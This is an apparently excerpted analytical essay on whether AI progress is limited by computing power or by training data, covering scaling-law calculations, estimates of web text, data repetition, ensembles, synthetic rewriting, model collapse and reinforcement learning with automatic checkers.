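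Outsiders can see hardware more easily than data. Large data centers take up land and draw a lot of power, whereas a company can keep a private archive on a few disks. Seeing what the chips are doing is harder. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check these disclosures. Small or scattered hardware is also harder to track. Stein-Perlman notes that monitoring every training run above 10^26 operations is much easier than monitoring every run above 10^20. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses a risk that Plan A itself raises, which is that someone might quietly collect computing power equal to 5% to 10% of all the consumer hardware of 2026 if production of consumer electronics grew enough.

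### What unread data is worth without hardware

We can use the scaling formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to compare extra data with extra computing power. Suppose a model with 10^11 parameters has trained on 10^13 tokens. With the original constants, the penalty for the model's size is 406.4 / (10^11)^0.34, or 0.074. The penalty for its limited data is 410.7 / (10^13)^0.28, or 0.094. Adding both to E, which is 1.69, gives a loss of 1.858. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the training took 6 × 10^24 operations.

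| Change | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^11 | 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.858 |
| Ten times the data | 10^11 | 10^14 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.813 |
| Ten times the parameters | 10^12 | 10^13 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.818 |
| About 3.2 times as much of both | 3.2 × 10^11 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.808 |
| Ten times the data, same compute | 10^10 | 10^14 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.901 |

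Training a model on ten times the data improves it by almost the same amount as giving it ten times the parameters, and either change takes ten times the computing power. Multiplying both by about 3.2 takes the same computing power and improves the model slightly more.

Now suppose the developer finds ten times as much text but cannot get any more computing power. Training on all of it would require a model ten times smaller, and the loss would rise to 1.901. The developer would do better to ignore most of the new text, because the best choice for this computing budget is about 9 × 10^10 parameters and 1.1 × 10^13 tokens. That gives a loss of 1.858, the same to three decimal places as before the developer found the new text. Even an unlimited supply of similar text would therefore barely help this developer without more hardware.

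Extra hardware helps even without new text. With ten times the computing power and the same data, the developer can train a model ten times larger and get about 80% of the best possible improvement. But the data penalty of 0.094 would remain, so the loss could never fall below 1.784.

Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants change some of these results. Ten times the parameters would then lower the loss by 0.040, and ten times the data by only 0.021. The best model for the original budget would train on about 4 trillion tokens, so the developer would already have more text than it could use well. This strengthens the case that a developer needs more hardware to benefit from unread data.

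All of this assumes that the new text resembles the old. Learning from a small dataset about a missing skill would take little compute. Training the original model on 10 billion extra tokens would take 6 × 10^21 operations, a thousandth of what its first training took. So a data overhang may take very little hardware to exploit if it fills a gap in the original training data, even though an overhang of familiar text takes a lot.

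### Four combinations

Progress would be fastest when both overhangs are large. Many copies of a new system could run at once, and its developer could also train it on a large amount of unused material. Something similar existed before ChatGPT. Newman points out that the world then had both enormous chip factories and vast quantities of digital text ready for training. Progress was rapid, but it still took years, because factories had to make the AI chips and developers had to build the data centers. Faster progress would require the chips to be installed and the data prepared in advance.

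If the hardware overhang is large but little useful data remains unused, a developer can run many copies of a system but cannot teach them much from existing records. This could happen if Plan A collapsed in the late 2030s. Progress could still be very fast if the copies could improve their own algorithms or learn from their own attempts. Otherwise, the extra machines would mostly do more work at the existing level of ability.

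If a system had a large data overhang but little spare hardware, it would learn only as fast as its developer could find computing power. The developer would probably start with the data that covered the most important missing skills, which could bring some quick gains, but working through the rest would be slow. Video is a rough example in 2026, except that systems would not learn well from it with current methods, even with more chips.

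When both overhangs are small, progress depends on new chips, better algorithms and new experience. There is little reason to expect a sudden jump, although steady progress can still be fast. Language models trained mainly on public text are close to this situation today. In some areas, data has always been scarce. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Trent Kannegieter gave robotics and the teaching of specialized knowledge as examples where a shortage of good data limits progress.

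A better algorithm could suddenly turn small overhangs into large ones. If researchers found a way to train and run a model with a tenth of the computing power, chips that had been just enough for one such model would be enough for ten. If the new method could also learn from messy recordings that older methods could not use, it would create a data overhang at the same time. Epoch AI estimated that computing needs halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, a tenfold reduction takes a little over two years, and developers can use each gain as it comes. A sudden jump would require much faster progress in algorithms, or a single discovery that brought most of the reduction at once.

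## Would a system with the whole internet be limited by data or by computing power?

Learning from data takes computing power, so a system with access to every page on the web could still lack the chips to learn from most of them. If it had more than enough chips, it would get through the useful text and then have to wait for more. Which limit it reaches first depends on how much text there is, how large its model is, and how many operations per second its chips can perform.

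### From web page to knowledge

Before a system can learn from a page, it has to find the page, download it and decide whether it is worth learning.

A crawler finds pages by following links from pages it already has. This takes little computing power, but it misses anything behind a login or a search form. A system could also begin with Common Crawl, a free archive that most open training sets start from. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) count more than 250 billion pages in the archive.

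Downloading takes network capacity and some cooperation from websites, which can limit how many pages a visitor fetches per second or block crawlers altogether.

Filtering takes very little computing power. One common filter just checks that a page contains at least two occurrences of words such as "the" and "of". Even scoring 300 trillion tokens with a small language model of 100 million parameters would take 6 × 10^22 operations, one three-thousandth of what a model with 100 billion parameters would need to learn from them.

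Most of the computation goes into reading text, which takes about 2N operations per token, and learning from it, which takes about 6N, where N is the number of active parameters. Reading 300 trillion tokens a million at a time would take 300 million separate readings. Without notes, a model keeps nothing from one reading to the next, so it would not know everything it had read.

### How much text there is

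In the 2024 update of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public text from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. The average page had about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives a total of about 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion.

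| Stock | Tokens (trillions) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and private messages | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, as an equivalent number of text tokens | 300 | not estimated |
| Video, as an equivalent number of text tokens | 1,350 | not estimated |

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) still cites these figures for its statement that 200 trillion to 500 trillion tokens are available. Its experiments drew on a pool of 240 trillion tokens, extracted from everything in Common Crawl before 2023.

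Text in a single language can run short much sooner. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content. If its share of tokens is similar, the indexed web contains fewer than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese, about a fifth of what DeepSeek used to train one model.

To forecast when training would use up the stock, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, but that training on the same text several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. These two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. In 2024 the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Combining that trend with a forecast of computing power, they expected training sets to match the stock between 2026 and 2032,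 with a median of 2028. Chan and colleagues predict that after 2028 internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

Two years later, the forecast looks reasonable but perhaps slightly early. The 2.4-fold trend would have brought the largest training sets to about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, but DeepSeek reported 33 trillion. At the same growth rate, training sets would go from 33 trillion tokens to 400 trillion in 2029. Some of the leading companies do not publish their figures, so the largest training sets may already be closer to the trend.

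The forecast also assumed about 20 tokens per parameter. A model that used all 400 trillion tokens would then have about 20 trillion parameters and take about 5 × 10^28 operations to train. The highest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. Training computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the gap would close in a little under three years, which again points to 2029.

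### A worked example

Suppose a system has 3 × 10^14 tokens of text to process, a model with 10^11 active parameters, and chips that perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at around 40% of its top speed, would provide that speed.

- **Downloading the text.** At 4 bytes per token, the text comes to 1.2 × 10^15 bytes, or 1.2 petabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so the download takes 96,000 seconds, or about 27 hours.
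- **Reading it.** This takes 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^25 operations. At 4 × 10^19 per second, that is 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days.
- **Learning from it.** This takes three times as many operations, 1.8 × 10^26, and so about 52 days.

Computing power is the limit here. The text arrives almost 50 times faster than the system can learn from it, and all of it would fit on sixty 20-terabyte disks. But 52 days is not very long. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can already take three months or more.

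### What changes the answer

The size of the model matters most. The table uses the same text and chips throughout. Its last column shows how much text the system could learn from in a year if there were enough of it.

| Active parameters | Reading | Learning | Tokens learned per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^10 | 1.7 days | 5.2 days | 21,000 trillion |
| 10^11 | 17 days | 52 days | 2,100 trillion |
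| 10^12 | 174 days | 1.4 years | 210 trillion |
| 1.5 × 10^13 (20 tokens per parameter) | 7 years | 21 years | 14 trillion |

The download could also take much longer than 27 hours, because a full web page, with its code and scripts, is 10 to 20 times the size of its plain text, according to Villalobos and colleagues. A system that fetched every page itself would have to download 12 to 24 petabytes, which takes 11 to 22 days at 100 gigabits per second, about as long as reading the text. A connection ten times faster would cut this to a day or two, and a system that started from a saved archive could skip most of the download.

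Websites' rate limits are harder to get around. At 1,750 tokens per page, 300 trillion tokens come from about 170 billion pages. Fetching them all in 17 days would mean collecting about 114,000 pages per second. If every site allowed one page per second, a crawler could manage this by working on 114,000 sites at once, and the web has many more sites than that. But at one page per second, a site with 10 million pages takes 116 days and a site with a billion pages takes 32 years, however many chips the system has. Within weeks the system might have nearly all the small sites but very little of the largest forums and archives, unless it could get saved copies or make an agreement with the owners.

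With more computing power, download speed becomes more of a limit. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the supply at the end of 2025, or the equivalent of 2 million to 3 million H100s. If all of that went to the example at the same efficiency, training on the text would take about two days, and downloading full pages over a 100-gigabit connection would become the slowest step. In practice, OpenAI also needs those chips for research and for serving its users.

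"The whole internet" might also mean more than the public web. With 100,000 chips, training on all 3,100 trillion tokens in the table of stocks would take about a year and a half. Much of that data is social media and private messages, which Villalobos and colleagues expect to be lower in quality than ordinary web pages. They also call training on private messages a grave violation of privacy.

### How the example compares with real training runs

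The example needs more computation than was used to train most leading models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

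Training on all 300 trillion tokens would take at least 1.8 times the computation that went into most 2026 Claude models. With 10^26 operations, a model with 100 billion active parameters could train on about 170 trillion tokens, a little over half the text. A model with a trillion active parameters could train on about 17 trillion, or 6% of the text.

Some developers could use more computation than the example requires. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about five times as much, though it may be too high. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* page explains that when a developer does not report the computation, the estimate may come from details of the hardware and how long it ran. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

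Even a developer with 1.8 × 10^26 operations available might not want to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 300 trillion tokens, because the model is too small to make good use of so much text. In the corrected scaling formula, it has a size penalty of 0.068 and a data penalty of only 0.009. The same computation could train a model with 1.5 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The two penalties would then be 0.026 and 0.025, and the predicted loss would fall from 1.897 to 1.871. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the best choice is a smaller model, with about 430 billion parameters and 70 trillion tokens. Under either set of constants, the best choice leaves more than three-quarters of the text unused.

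This changes if the developer wants a small model because it expects to run it a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models train on up to 100 times the recommended amount of text for their size. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, 1.8 × 10^26 operations would train a model with about 120 billion parameters on about 245 trillion tokens, which is close to the example. That is more than all the good text on the indexed web, if only 10% to 40% of its 510 trillion tokens are worth using. A developer that trains small models this heavily could therefore run short of text while another with the same chips but larger models still had plenty. Villalobos and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale, with the stock of text running out about a year sooner if developers used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

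### Choosing what to learn

Developers with limited computing power filter the web before training on it, and they discard most of it. Of the collections that Mohri and colleagues tested, RefinedWeb, made with simple rules about language, repetition and common words, keeps 13% of Common Crawl. DCLM-Baseline also removes duplicates and pages that score badly with a classifier, a small program trained to recognize good text, and keeps 2.1%. In the worked example, the system would need about a week to learn what the RefinedWeb rules kept from the 300 trillion tokens, and about a day to learn what DCLM-Baseline kept.

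Better-chosen text can save a lot of computation. Patel and Han took one published model design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two. Using text from 2025 instead of 2019 cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of about 12. Better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Filtering does not account for all of this gain. The 2019 collection had only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the later collections drew on the whole web and extracted text better. The experiments were also tiny, with at most 10^19 operations each, and the scores came from fairly easy tests. Patel and Han suspect that the gain shrinks as models grow. A small model has little room to store poor text, but a large one may be able to absorb a lot of it and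 still learn what is useful.

Mohri and colleagues tested this by training models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, going over the text many times. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computation, but the best with a lot of computation and at least 330 million parameters.

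They then added junk, including up to eight times as much text with each document's words in random order. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. Shuffled text still contains some information, since a scrambled sentence about the capital of France has "France" and "Paris" close together.

This does not mean that a developer should stop filtering now. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so models trained on it had little to learn from. In these experiments, filtering fails when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, but the worked example has the opposite conditions. Mohri and colleagues project that for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text might start to beat RefinedWeb at about 10^30 operations. That is roughly a thousand times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and the example's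 chips would need about 800 years to perform them. The projection also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, because the largest sample they trained on was 24,000 times smaller than the full pool.

It is less clear how quickly developers should loosen their filters as they get more computing power. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked documents by how well they matched the tests the model would face. It predicted that the best choice at 10^23 operations was to keep the top 30% of one collection and the top 10% of another. A thousand times more computation would multiply those shares by about 5.6 and 2.6, so at 10^26 operations a developer would keep all of the first collection and about a quarter of the second.

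I would not put much weight on so long an extrapolation.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that similar tests showed no clear trend between computation and the best share of data to keep, and suggests that extrapolation explains the difference. The case for selecting data is stronger at small budgets. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), small German models did better after 3.6 passes over a dense selection of 28 billion tokens than after one pass over 100 billion varied tokens.

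A capable system could also use its own full model to choose what to learn from. In the worked example, it could read everything in 17 days and then learn from the best tenth in another 5, using 7.8 × 10^25 operations in total. Reading first takes less computation than learning from everything if the system then learns from less than two-thirds of what it reads. If it applied the RefinedWeb rules first, it would have 39 trillion tokens left to read, which would take a little over two days.

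Choosing training text well raises its average quality but cannot add a skill that nobody has written about. A strict filter can also reduce coverage by removing the only pages on an unusual subject.

### After the system has learned the stock

Once a system has learned the useful text that already exists, it depends on new text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024. The indexed web grows much more slowly, because much of what people write goes to closed platforms and private chats, and old pages disappear. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it grows by 0% to 10% a year, or at most about 51 trillion tokens.

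The system in the example learns about 5.8 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, it could learn from a million new scientific papers in less than four minutes, and from a year's growth of the indexed web in nine days or less. It would then have no new public text to learn from for the rest of the year.

Paying people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The system could learn all of it in about 15 days.

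The flow of useful information is even smaller, because much new text repeats older text. A thousand news stories about one discovery add little to the first few. AI-written text makes the volume of new text an even worse measure of new information. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, nearly as much as the highest estimate of the indexed web's growth. At this stage, faster chips would let the system learn about a discovery minutes sooner but would not speed up the discovery itself.

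### When each limit applies

A system with C useful operations per second and N active parameters can learn from C/(6N) tokens per second. Computing power is the limit if the system doesn't have time to learn from all the useful text available. Otherwise, data is the limit.

With 10^11 active parameters, the system in the example could learn the indexed web in about three months, and would then have to wait for new text. With 10^12, it would need about two and a half years. If the web grew by 10% a year, a system with more than about 4 × 10^12 could not keep up with the new pages, so computing power would remain the limit unless the system filtered those pages.

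Over time, data becomes more limiting relative to computing power. AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If developers split that growth equally between larger models and more text, they would want about 1.6 times as much text each year as the year before, while the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year. Developers can delay the shortage by building larger models, loosening their filters, or reusing and rewriting text.

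For skills that few web pages cover, data is the limit from the start.

Computing power can also become the limit again after a system has used up the text, because a new model design usually has to learn from the beginning but can use the same text as the old one. Forethought makes this point about research experiments. Running more of them takes more computing power, but they can all use the same data. If an AI system redesigned itself ten times and trained each version on the text in the example, it would need 1.8 × 10^27 operations but no new text.

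## How far computation can replace data

Once the system in the worked example has learned from all the useful text, it could use its chips to get more out of the data it already has. It could go over the text again, train larger models on it, rewrite it, or set itself problems and check the answers.

### Reading the same text again

Most early large language models saw each page of their training data only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much additional passes help. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes through 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size on a single pass through 178 billion unique tokens. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

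Later passes add less. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for D', the amount of fresh text that would do as much good as the repeated text:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they put at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
| --- | --- |
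| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition. In the formula, extra passes never do harm, but real models can overfit, meaning they memorize their training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same text.

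Researchers trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters and compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A second pass was 87% to 102% as useful as new text. Repeated tokens were on average half as useful as new ones after four or five passes if the model had trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. In a separate test, models of different sizes trained on the same billion tokens. The best number of passes was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and 4 for one with 2 billion.

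It is unclear how much repetition is worth for the largest models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a formula in which the value of repetition has a ceiling that falls as models and datasets grow together. Unlimited repetition would be worth about 3.2 extra copies of the data for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, but only half a copy for one with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The second figure is an extrapolation to a model more than 160 times larger than any they trained. Chai and Xiong also dispute part of the result. In their measurements, repeats became more valuable as the number of tokens per parameter rose, while Qin and colleagues inferred the opposite from a fitted curve.

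### Larger models and groups of models

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. With the usual training settings, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the models worse, and the lowest loss they could reach was 3.75.

Much of the problem was weak regularization, meaning that the training method did too little to discourage memorizing. A common form of regularization is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

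Ensembles did better still. In an ensemble, separately trained models each predict the next token, and the developer averages their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a single model tends to learn only some of the useful patterns in the text, and models that start from different random parameters learn different ones.

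Kim and colleagues estimated that an ensemble of unlimited size, made of unlimited-size models, would reach a loss of 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. This figure comes from several extrapolations, each building on the one before. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the usual method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

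That gain took a lot of computation. If each of the five models made 16 passes, training took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends a model with 10 million parameters for this much text, and training that model for one pass would take about 1/11,000 as many operations. Running the result need not take much computation, though. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models to generate text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

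In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to build an ensemble with less computation. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every two passes through the data. Between copies they raised and then lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, so that the copies would differ. They also trained each new copy to match the predictions of the one before. Then they used a separate sample of text to decide how much weight each copy should get. After 960 passes, the ensemble performed as well as their reference method would with 12.9 times as much text.

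Those 960 passes took about 10^21 operations, a tiny amount for a leading developer. But computation grows with both parameters and tokens, so doing the same with 10 trillion tokens and a proportionally larger model would take about 10^31 operations. The 100,000 chips in the worked example would need about 8,000 years to perform them. Methods like this could therefore get much more out of a small, valuable archive, but not out of the whole web.

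Adding chips would not always help, either. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that the best results can take a prohibitive number of training steps that must run one after another. A developer with a deadline may therefore have to accept a worse model.

### Rewriting the text

A model can also write new versions of the documents it has. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again started with 200 million tokens, and had a model rewrite each web page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Training on the rewrites along with the originals lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model from 3.55 to 3.41. Training on 1.48 times as much original text would have had the same effect, and the gain had almost stopped growing by the 32nd rewrite. Splitting each page into parts and inserting an explanation of how each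 part follows from the last worked better, matching the effect of 1.80 times as much original text.

The rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, had trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may have come from that earlier training. Kim and colleagues think the result would hold without an outside model, but they could not afford to train a good enough rewriter from scratch.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided the problem by training the model that writes the synthetic text on the same text as the final model. They first found pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They then trained a model to produce the second document in each pair from the first, and applied it to the whole collection. The model often took an idea from the original document and wrote something different about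 it. The largest test used 50 billion tokens of distinct original text and a trillion training tokens in total. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that this method closed up to 60% of the performance gap between repeating the text 20 times and having 20 times as much distinct text.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports the strongest result. Yu and Xiong gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the recommended amount of text. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to rewrite that text, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and covering what the first model had not yet learned. Whenever the first model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and produced a new batch. The method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much text as plain repetition. The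 rewriter had already trained on other text, so outside knowledge may have helped here too, although the reward for faithfulness should have limited it.

Large models may gain less from paraphrased text. Qin and colleagues extrapolate their formula to predict that paraphrasing will stop being useful at about 7 billion parameters when a model has at least four times the recommended amount of text. Their paraphrasing method was fairly simple, using a small model and no feedback about what the model being trained still lacked, so better paraphrasing might help larger models too.

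Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster. These experiments did not restrict the supply of web text, so they show mainly that rewriting can save computing power. The format of the rewritten text also matters. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens and got the best results from tables, math problems, tutorials, and lists of questions and answers.

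### Model collapse

Training on the output of other models can cause model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. When each generation of models learns from text that the previous one wrote, rare material gradually disappears.

Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions some obscure fact. A model learns from these documents and writes a thousand new ones, mentioning the fact at the same rate on average. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents mentions it. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents cannot recover the fact. If this process repeats, the chance that the fact has vanished after five generations is about 73%. Unusual words, styles and opinions disappear in the same way, so the text becomes more and more uniform.

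This calculation assumes that the developer discards the original documents. If those documents stay in every training set, the fact can become a smaller share of the data but cannot disappear from it. Developers have saved copies of the older web, so they don't need to discard it.

Experiments mostly support this reply. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that a new model trained on a mixture of original text and text by an earlier model of the same size could do better than the earlier model. Yu and Xiong generated new text in about three rounds and did not see it become more uniform. Kang and colleagues had mixed results. Rephrased web pages did no harm, but mixtures containing invented textbook chapters showed some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. This may be because the chapters were less closely tied to real documents than the rephrased pages were.

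None of these studies went beyond a few rounds, and Kang and colleagues tested only one. Collapse looks avoidable for a developer who keeps good human text and bases new text on it. It is harder to rule out for models trained on new web pages, where human and AI writing are already mixed.

### How processing can help without new information

It seems odd that a model could learn more from text that another model derived from the same data. There is even a theorem that appears to forbid it. The data processing inequality says that if Y is evidence about X, and someone computes Z from Y alone, then Z contains no more information about X than Y did:

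I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here X could be the world, Y the text that people have written about it, and Z any rewritten version of that text. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to work things out. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97, and the number alone is, in principle, enough to find them. Writing the primes down adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it saves a reader the search. For a number hundreds of digits long, it could save more work than all the world's computers could do. A model in training has only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it misses much of what its data implies. Extra processing can write out some of those implications in a form the model can learn.

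In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a page of text shows only the word that actually came next, perhaps "sofa". A trained model gives some probability to "couch" and "chair" as well, so a new model that learns to match these probabilities can learn from one page that the words are similar, rather than working it out from many. Kim and colleagues found a related effect in their 2026 experiments, where placing the original page after its rewrites worked better than placing it before them. They suspect that predicting a detailed page from a simpler version is harder and so teaches more. They connect this to epiplexity, a recently proposed measure of how much structure a learner can pick up from data.

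However, processing data cannot reveal facts that the data doesn't determine. Rewriting old newspapers, for example, will not reveal who won a later election unless the facts in them already settle the result. This limit is much less restrictive in mathematics and games. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows the rules needs only computation to find it.

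### Problems with checkable answers

Game-playing programs replaced human data with computation years ago. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games, and improved by playing against itself. Transformer notes that it mastered the game in four hours of training. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, which usually gave it a better move than its first guess. It then learned to guess the moves the search favored and to predict who would win from each position, so the next round of searching started from better guesses. The rules determined who won each game, so nobody had to label the moves as good or bad.

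Reinforcement learning lets a language model learn from mathematics and programming in a similar way, because a program can check the answers. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters solves a certain kind of problem in only 1% of attempts. With 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving a given problem at least once. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, this takes about 10^18 operations per problem, or 10^24 for a million problems. This would yield correct solutions to nearly a million problems that the model usually fails, using a tenth of the computation it took to pretrain DeepSeek's larger model.

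The checker has to be very reliable. In this example, 99% of the attempts are wrong, so training on all of them would teach the model very little. A checker that accepted every correct answer but also 2% of the wrong ones would still produce a bad training set, because about two-thirds of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

Proof checkers come close to the ideal way of replacing data with computation. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), a Lean version followed the day after the models found the proof. The proof could not have been in the training data, because nobody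 had written it, but a computer could still confirm that it was right. A developer can add such a result to the next model's training data without needing more human-written text. However, the models had learned their mathematics largely from human writing, so the example does not show that a system could do without it from the start.

Elsewhere, the main difficulty is finding good ways to check answers. Programs are fairly easy to test, although a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. No simple program can check whether legal advice is sound or a research question is worth asking. Even where automatic checks are possible, someone has to design the tasks. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits this work. His company makes environments that teach models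 to resist hidden malicious instructions, and only a limited number of people have the skills to design good attacks.

AI systems may take over some of that work. Forethought points out that it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, so a system could build tasks beyond its own ability. This is plausible for programming but less convincing for tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is.

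### Thinking longer to produce better examples

If no checker exists, a system can still improve on its first answer by working on it longer. It might use 100,000 tokens to draft, criticize and revise a plan, then train a new version to produce a plan of that quality in 1,000 tokens. The new version could use another 100,000 tokens to improve the plan further. Researchers call this loop iterated distillation and amplification. Forethought expects that future AI systems could use it to make training examples better than the best human work, though this would take considerable computing power.

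So far, the evidence comes from much weaker models. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, started from the idea that a finished text leaves out most of the thinking behind it. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to add the missing background and reasoning to mathematical web pages, then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the expanded pages. The model solved 25.4% of the problems on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages. Training on step-by-step paraphrases instead gave a score of 19.4%, so much of the gain came from making the reasoning explicit in some form.

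GPT-4o-mini was much stronger than the small model, which may simply have learned from it. Ruan and colleagues therefore also had the small model write its own additions, after a little initial help. It improved over three rounds, and it improved more when it wrote several candidate explanations for each passage. Their method favors the explanations that best account for what the author wrote next, so the human text partly checks them. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports similar benefits from adding reasoning to ordinary training text, in runs of up to 100 billion tokens, with the largest gains on tasks that need reasoning.

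Longer thinking is less reliable when the system has nothing to check its conclusions against. It can reason its way to a mistake, which the next version will then learn. The number of possible rounds of improvement probably depends on how often the system can catch its own errors, and nobody has measured that for leading models on open-ended work.

### How people learn from so few words

Even with all of these methods, models learn from far more words than people do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by age 20. DeepSeek's model trained on about 100,000 times as many.

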